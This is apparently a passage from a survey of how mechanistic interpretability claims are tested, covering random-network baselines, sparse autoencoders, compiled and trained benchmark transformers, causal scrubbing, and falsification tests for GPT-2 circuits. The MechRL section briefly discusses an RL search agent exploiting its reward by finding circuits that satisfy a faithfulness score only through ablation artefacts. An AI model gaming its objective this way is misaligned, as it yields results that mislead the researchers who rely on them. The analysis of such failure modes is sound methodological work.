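Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If one random network did as well, the p-value would be 0.095.

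They say that no dead salmon artifacts can remain if all the weights are random. This is slightly too strong, because a random network tested against 20 others would still come first one time in 21. They also tested each of BERT's 12 layers separately. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would need at least 239 random networks, so 20 are too few to correct for multiple comparisons, which is the problem the salmon illustrated.

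Many apparent findings were no longer significant under this test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the results for the middle layers remained significant, and the estimated effects were much smaller. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with only 20 comparisons the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

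A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer, so the comparison measured what the later layers add to the embeddings. The final layers did significantly better than random ones. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper says that random layers "decreased" a measure of fit from 0.12 to 0.38, which is an increase.

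A significant result shows that training produced something the method can detect, but not that the explanation is correct. The two rival circuits in the four-unit XOR network have the same score, so they would also get the same p-value. Méloux and colleagues themselves call this kind of check a very low bar.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few feature directions,

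$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $z_j$ are zero on any one token. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one after reading the texts that activate it most. They then score the description. In a method called fuzzing, a language model reads texts with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

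In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random version scored lower in the smallest. The researchers also ran a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores for this control were close to chance.

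The control suggests that the random models scored well because their inputs already had a structure that an SAE could find. Suppose word vectors are sums of a few features, $x = Dz$, with most of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in toy experiments random layers seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the inputs' existing structure or this added sparsity matters more.

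Features in random models usually responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it can get a high score even though the network has done no interesting computation on the word. But the range of tokens can't replace the score, because features in the noise control also responded to a wide range and had no meaning.

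Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from other researchers, who accepted the results but attributed part of them to how the descriptions were produced and scored.

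Later work suggests that other checks can separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2. But when the researchers retrained the SAEs from different random starting points, the features found in the random model did not reappear. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE, and its detection scores did differ:

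| Model | Random weights | Trained | Features detected in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The researchers made only one random version of each model, so the p-value formula above could not give a value below 0.5 for any of them. But the gaps are large and similar in all three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

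### Making the autoencoder random instead

A random network tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it depends on what the SAE learned. They kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values, or limited how far the directions could move from those values. In others they fixed the encoder, the part that determines which features are active.

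In one test, called causal editing, the researchers replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The two columns come from different SAE designs.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Causal editing |
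|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs holds mainly for the version whose directions stay near their random starting values. That constraint still allows a lot of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could gain a similarity of 0.6 with some other, learned direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature.

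The strictly random versions did clearly worse on both tests in the table. They give more reason to doubt a third test, which measures how well the single best feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text. On that test, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, because with over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

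Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. When all the features were equally common, one design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200. A researcher could not detect these failures from the reconstruction score alone.

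Training time is another control, because an SAE should generally improve as it trains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran a standard set of benchmark metrics on SAE snapshots taken throughout training and found that scores on some metrics got worse.

### Random components and other tasks' circuits

Random controls are also useful inside a trained model. When Li and Subramani measured how consistent and specific circuits are, they checked first that the circuits mattered at all. Removing any large set of components may damage a model, so they compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, matched for size and for the mix of attention heads and MLPs. With $\mathrm{acc}$ for accuracy on the task, their measure is

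$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set removed})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact model})}.$$

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

Circuits made of heads and MLPs clearly beat this control on five of the six tasks, all but one in Boolean logic. But as described earlier, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own circuit. A researcher who used only the random control could therefore easily mistake generally important components for a mechanism specific to the task.

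Li and Subramani then removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For addition, this reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, it reduced accuracy on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

The match between circuits and random sets can't have been exact in every case. With EAP-IG, more than 93% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLPs. A circuit of 20 components would include about 19 of the model's 26 MLPs, leaving only seven for the random set. Removing an MLP probably does more damage than removing a head, so the random sets for these models may have been too easy to beat.

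Consistency across examples also needs a control. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that its circuits were most consistent near the start and became less so. Its accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of this time. Circuits for different examples can therefore share most of their components before the model has learned the task.

### Programs compiled into transformers

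To test directly whether an explanation is right, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into transformer weights. The compiler turns operations on single tokens into MLP layers and operations that combine information from several positions into attention heads. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

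The program from earlier examples computes the share of "x" tokens at each position. It marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to and including that position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP computes the marks and a later attention head averages them.

Researchers can use such a network to test what a method's results mean. For example, a probe could predict the marks perfectly from the embeddings, because these already identify each token. The network computes the marks only later, in the MLP, so a successful probe does not show where a step of the algorithm happens. Researchers can also count the true edges that a circuit search misses and the false ones it includes.

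Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights are zero and a researcher can read each variable directly from its own dimensions. A method might succeed only for this reason, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method could also fail because it relies on some property of ordinary networks that compiled ones lack.

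Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream, so that variables had to share dimensions. A compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the uncompressed network. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of a category. The original program was no longer an exact description of the compressed network.

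### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. They assigned each variable of an algorithm to a network component, then trained the network so that swapping the component's value had the same effect on the output as swapping the variable's value in the algorithm. Unlike distributed alignment search, this method keeps the mapping fixed and changes the network's weights.

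The existing version of this training allows components outside the circuit to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped values in one of those components. They trained the networks until both the original requirement and the new one held on every validation example. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without the penalty, but had little effect with it.

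Even when the mechanism is known, which components appear to matter depends partly on the kind of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced values with averages, only the components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some others did too. This happens because the penalty allows a component outside the circuit to add the same value on every input, and zero ablation removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

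The benchmark can distinguish search methods that looked equally good on circuits found by hand. On 16 of the models, ACDC identified the true edges significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. The benchmark also provided the known circuits for the tests where faithfulness misranked pairs.

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. One of their findings weakens this argument. The models had very small gradients, possibly because the models had been trained to perfection, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on ordinary models with larger gradients.

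Success may not carry over either. A score that always identifies the right circuit in InterpBench may fail on a model with several ways to get the answer, because each InterpBench model does only one task and has little redundancy. The training does not allow a second working copy of the circuit that could preserve the old answer after a swap. The benchmark's IOI model has a simplified, three-step circuit, while GPT-2 Small has eight backup name movers.

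### The chance that a passing explanation is true

Known mechanisms let researchers estimate two error rates, how often a true explanation fails and how often a false one passes. Suppose that 95% of true explanations and 30% of false ones pass some threshold, and that a fifth of the explanations researchers propose are true. Out of 1,000 candidates, we would expect:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
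| True | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| False | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The chance that a passing explanation is true is therefore

$$\frac{0.95\times0.2}{0.95\times0.2+0.30\times0.8} = \frac{190}{430} \approx 44\%.$$

Failing is more informative, since only 10 of the 570 explanations that fail are true.

A narrower confidence interval does not change the 44%. Suppose the threshold is an average score of 0.90 and the table describes the exact averages. One of the 240 false explanations has an average of 0.95. Its Hoeffding interval is 0.92 to 0.98 with 2,000 trials and 0.947 to 0.953 with 200,000 trials, so it passes both times even though it is false. The same is true of the other 239, so 190 of the 430 explanations that pass are still true.

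More data would help if some explanations had passed by luck. If 40 of the 240 had averages just below the threshold, a large enough sample would reject them, and the chance would rise to 190/390, or 49%. To raise it further, the researcher would have to change the test or propose better candidates.

The rate at which false explanations pass matters much more:

| False explanations that pass | Chance that a passing explanation is true |
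|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 95% | 20% |

In the last row, true and false explanations pass equally often, so the chance that an explanation is true stays at 20% after it passes. When used to judge whether features reflect learned computation, the SAE description scores in the largest Pythia model came close to this case.

Estimating this rate takes many models as well as many prompts. Suppose researchers tested one false circuit in each of InterpBench's 86 models and 26 passed. The estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 40%. The chance that a passing explanation is true would then be between 37% and 54%. The false circuits would also have to resemble the mistakes researchers make. Random circuits are usually easy to reject, so they would make the rate look too low.

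The share of candidate explanations that are true depends on how researchers come up with them, and a benchmark can't measure that share. If half were true instead of a fifth, an explanation that passed would have a 76% chance of being true. It is also uncertain whether the benchmark's error rates apply to a large language model, where redundancy could let more false explanations pass. If a fifth of candidates were true and 60% of the false ones passed, a researcher who relied on the benchmark's error rates would put the chance that a passing explanation is true at 44%, when it was 28%.

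## Tests that try to refute a mechanistic claim

Benchmarks with known mechanisms show how often a type of test accepts false explanations, but they can't show whether a particular explanation of a real model is false. To test that explanation, researchers need to derive a prediction from it that could turn out to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current interpretations don't meet these requirements.

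### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to turn a hypothesis about a mechanism into many changes that should not affect the network's behavior. The researcher supplies a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a map from each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, the researcher can replace a part's value on one input with its value on any other input for which the corresponding step gives the same result.

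For the task with two pairs of shapes, the hypothesis could be that one group of units records whether the first pair matches and another group does the same for the second pair. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, such as triangle-triangle, triangle-square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Give the first group its values from a random input whose first pair also matches, such as one that begins square-square.
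3. Give the second group its values from another random input whose second pair also differs.
4. Give every part that the hypothesis treats as unimportant its value from any random input.
5. If the hypothesis also covers earlier steps, make the same kind of replacement for the parts that feed into each group, back to the input.
6. Run the network on this mixture, repeat with many reference inputs, and measure how much worse it does.

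If the first group stores which shape came first, and later layers use this, step 2 will often change the answer, and the resulting loss of performance counts against the hypothesis. Interchange interventions instead change a variable's value and check whether the model gives the predicted new answer.

Redwood Research measured the share of performance that survived,

$$r = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

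where $L$ is the average loss (lower is better) and "shuffled" means that the labels are randomly reassigned. In a small network that checks whether brackets balance, one claim named the three attention heads that pass the relevant information to the output. Two further claims described how those heads get it. Adding one of these to the first claim gave 88% or 84%, and testing all three together gave 72%. A single run could combine values from up to 51 inputs.

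The team also tested a simple account of induction, the copying of repeated patterns, in a two-layer language model. This account recovered only 35% of the performance, but that rose to 86% after they allowed information to flow along several more routes.

These percentages are hard to compare because a vaguer hypothesis permits fewer replacements. A hypothesis that permitted none would recover 100% without explaining anything. The rise from 35% to 86% therefore reflects both a better account of induction and a less demanding test.

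### When errors cancel

A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel on average. Suppose a network receives a number $x$ and a bit $s$, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The right answer is $x+s$, but the network always outputs $x+s+1$, so its average error is 1. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores $s$. Scrubbing therefore takes $s$ from a random input. For $x=5$ there are four equally likely cases:

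| Real $s$ | Substituted $s$ | Right answer | Scrubbed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The average error is still 1, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. A larger sample would only confirm this. Squaring the errors would reveal the problem by raising the average from 1 to 1.5. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the network's own would reveal it too, but would also penalise a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random noise.

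Redwood Research described similar failures. In one, a hypothesis leaves out the heads in GPT-2 Small that push against the right name. This makes the model look better, which can hide a loss caused by another omission. In another, two noise terms are always equal, but scrubbing samples them independently. If each has variance 1, this reduces the variance of their sum from 4 to 2, so the scrubbed network may do better than it should.

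The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, or test a replacement if no other input has the required property.

The researchers hoped to solve the cancellation problem with an adversary who makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. This wouldn't work in the example above, because the adversary could only add that $s$ matters for some or all values of $x$, and the average error would stay at 1. An adversary who could choose the worst permitted replacement would raise the average to 1.5 by always substituting $s=1$.

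Buck Shlegeris, a Redwood Research co-author, wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but called the results on the indirect object task mediocre. He said the work had led the team to stop doing interpretability research, and suggested that few others adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

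Causal scrubbing made resampling, one part of the method, a common alternative to mean ablation, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

### Predict, intervene, validate

Causal scrubbing doesn't prevent researchers from adjusting a hypothesis until it passes. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, addresses this with a three-stage procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate (PIV):

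1. Predict: derive a measurable prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating any test data, and test it on new models.
2. Intervene: change the proposed mechanism directly, with controls and at several strengths, to see whether the effect grows with the dose.
3. Validate: test the claim outside the original conditions without readjusting any settings.

The worked case uses Elman networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state $h$ according to

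$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(W h_t+u_{x_t}),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $u_{x_t}$ depends on the current symbol. The proposed mechanism is a set of input-invariant dimensions, parts of the hidden state that further symbols do not disturb. Such dimensions would be useful for a question like "has 'ab' appeared yet?", where the answer stays "yes" once it becomes "yes". In a companion paper, Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, connects regions that the state never leaves to correct answers on longer sequences.

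| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict, 300 new models | AUROC 0.97, precision 97.8%, recall 92.0% |
| Intervene | the change broke the behaviour in 393 of 393 cases |
| Validate, at 12.5 times the original scale | 160 of 160 successes |

AUROC is the chance that the prediction ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The other two figures mean that if half of the 300 models were positive cases, the prediction would correctly identify 138 of those 150 and wrongly flag about three of the other 150. If the 393 interventions were independent, the true rate at which they break the behaviour would be above 99% with 95% confidence.

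Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. This is useful because a test that every hypothesis passed would provide no evidence. But this count doesn't give the rate at which false hypotheses pass, since that requires knowing which of the 15 were true.

A wrong account could pass the prediction stage if it relied on something that merely accompanies the mechanism. For example, networks that trained well might have both the invariant dimensions and correct behaviour on long sequences. The interventions make this less likely, but they may show only that a component matters, not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers.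 The immediate effect comes partly from disrupting other regions. Graded doses help rule out effects that appear only under extreme disturbance, though a component with a different role could also have a graded effect.

The validation stage can miss the same errors if the misleading correlation persists at the larger scale. PIV is also designed for claims about populations of models. Researchers can train 300 small networks with little compute, but there is only one published GPT-2 Small. They can use new prompts to test whether a claim about this model generalises to other inputs, but not whether other models would learn the same mechanism.

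### Checking a circuit found by optimisation

Automated searches add another risk, because they can exploit weaknesses in the score they optimise. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 Small. Its reward at each step was the increase in

$$\Phi = w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\tau-f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left out of $K=3{,}000$ candidates, $f$ is faithfulness, $\tau$ is a target for it, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Once $f$ reaches the target, the agent gains only by removing more edges. It gets the same reward for any circuit of the same size that meets the target, even one that works only because of the ablation.

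Khadka therefore added three checks. Necessity tests whether faithfulness drops sharply when the circuit is removed from the full model. Specificity tests whether a random circuit of the same size is unfaithful. Component recovery measures how many components of a published circuit the new one contains. On seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, faithfulness after removal was between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00. For the six behaviours with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components.

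The necessity check can't detect unnecessary edges. The full network would pass perfectly, because the formula for $f$ gives 0 when every edge is cut. On the indirect object task, Khadka's circuit had 1,123 edges and a faithfulness of 0.96, while the search method ACDC found one with 211 edges and a faithfulness of 0.90. Many of the extra edges may add little, and removing the larger circuit wouldn't show this. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

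The specificity check has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons with random circuits, since it can't exclude another good circuit.

Component recovery is the only one of the three that uses evidence from outside the reward, but a large circuit can pass it too easily. Every attention head in GPT-2 Small has more than 400 edges, and the circuits for the seven new behaviours had between 480 and 1,175 edges. If one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, a random set of 480 edges would recover any given head about 99.8% of the time. The agent's circuits may be concentrated on fewer components than a random set, which would make the 42 matches more impressive. To judge this, readers would also need to know how many components were in the agent's circuits but not in the published ones. A published circuit could also contain a mistake, which even a perfect match would reproduce.

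Khadka used 20 pairs of prompts per behaviour and kept the most faithful of several attempts. Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts would help rule out a lucky selection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires this for single heads, along with matched controls and a score with room to fall. If a model is already guessing, removing an important head can't lower its accuracy much.

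### Stating the assumptions

All these tests depend on assumptions about what an intervention does. Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should follow five rules:

1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
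5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The idea of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim comes from econometrics, where researchers expect this of each other even though they still disagree about causes. For the indirect object circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a parallel one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

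Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers supports the proposal only weakly. Two coders judged whether each paper treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions. Either 19 or 26 papers did, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 for this question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu see the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also reflect unclear coding rules or the coders reading only abstracts.

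In their smaller audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu overlook the completeness test in Wang and colleagues' indirect object paper and so record no test there that could have falsified its claims. They also criticise the paper for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues did not publish until a year later.

Readers can't check an assumption they don't know about, so the case for disclosure holds regardless of these counts. However, a paper could follow the fourth rule just by naming a result that would refute an assumption, without running the experiment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these disclosures could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

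Asiaee's checklist for certified scores covers what the researcher measured and how precisely, while Lin and Liu's rules cover why the measurement would identify a mechanism. A paper could follow the checklist perfectly without stating its assumption that no other pathway matters. It could also state all its assumptions but base its conclusion on 20 prompts with no margin of error. Researchers need both the checklist and the rules, and they still need to run an experiment that could refute the claim.

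### One claim, several ways to fail

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small is one of the name movers. *Interpretive Validity* (2026) points out that calling it a name mover could mean that its activations affect the answer, that it performs the copying step of an algorithm, or that its function is to identify the indirect object. Each reading needs different evidence, and ablating the head supports only the first.

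The following experiments could refute the claim that this head copies whichever name the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed. The thresholds are illustrative, and a researcher would have to set them before running the experiments.

| Test | Result that would count against the claim | How a false claim could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing: take the head's output from other prompts with the answer "Mary", and resample everything outside the proposed circuit | The logit difference falls by more than 10% | The circuit omits heads that push against the answer, which hides the loss |
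| Prediction: register that the head will copy "John" on 90% of new prompts if the S-inhibition signal marks "Mary" instead | It does so on clearly fewer than 90% | The patched signal also carries something else, and the head responds to that |
| Graded doses: scale the head's output from 0 to 100% while holding the backup heads fixed | The logit of "Mary" does not rise with the dose | An earlier component did the copying and this head only passes the name on |
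| New conditions: use sentences with three names, two of them repeated | The head copies a repeated name that the S-inhibition heads have suppressed | The new sentences allow the same shortcut as the old ones |
| Necessity: remove the whole proposed circuit | The model still prefers "Mary" | The circuit matters, but this head does something else in it |
| Specificity: replace the head with others from the same layer | They copy the name equally well | The head is special for a different reason |
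| Component recovery: run an independent search | The circuit it finds leaves out the head | The search includes almost every head |
| Disclosed assumption: patching uses no inactive pathway | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their normal range | Only the combination of neuron values is unusual |

A failure in either of the last two rows would be weaker evidence against the claim, because the search could be wrong or the patch could be misleading even if the head does copy names.

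To support the copying claim, a researcher might also train a direction to represent which name is suppressed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends comparing this direction with one trained on shuffled labels. If both change the answer equally often, the experiment provides no evidence that the first direction represents the suppressed name.

When Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, they refuted the stronger claim that the model needs its name movers to do the task, but not the claim that the name movers copy names.

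The most useful tests separate explanations that normally make the same prediction. On ordinary prompts, "copy the name that occurs once" and "copy the name that is not suppressed" both predict "Mary", so causal scrubbing would give them the same score. If a researcher changes the suppression signal but not the sentence, the first rule still predicts "Mary" and the second predicts "John".
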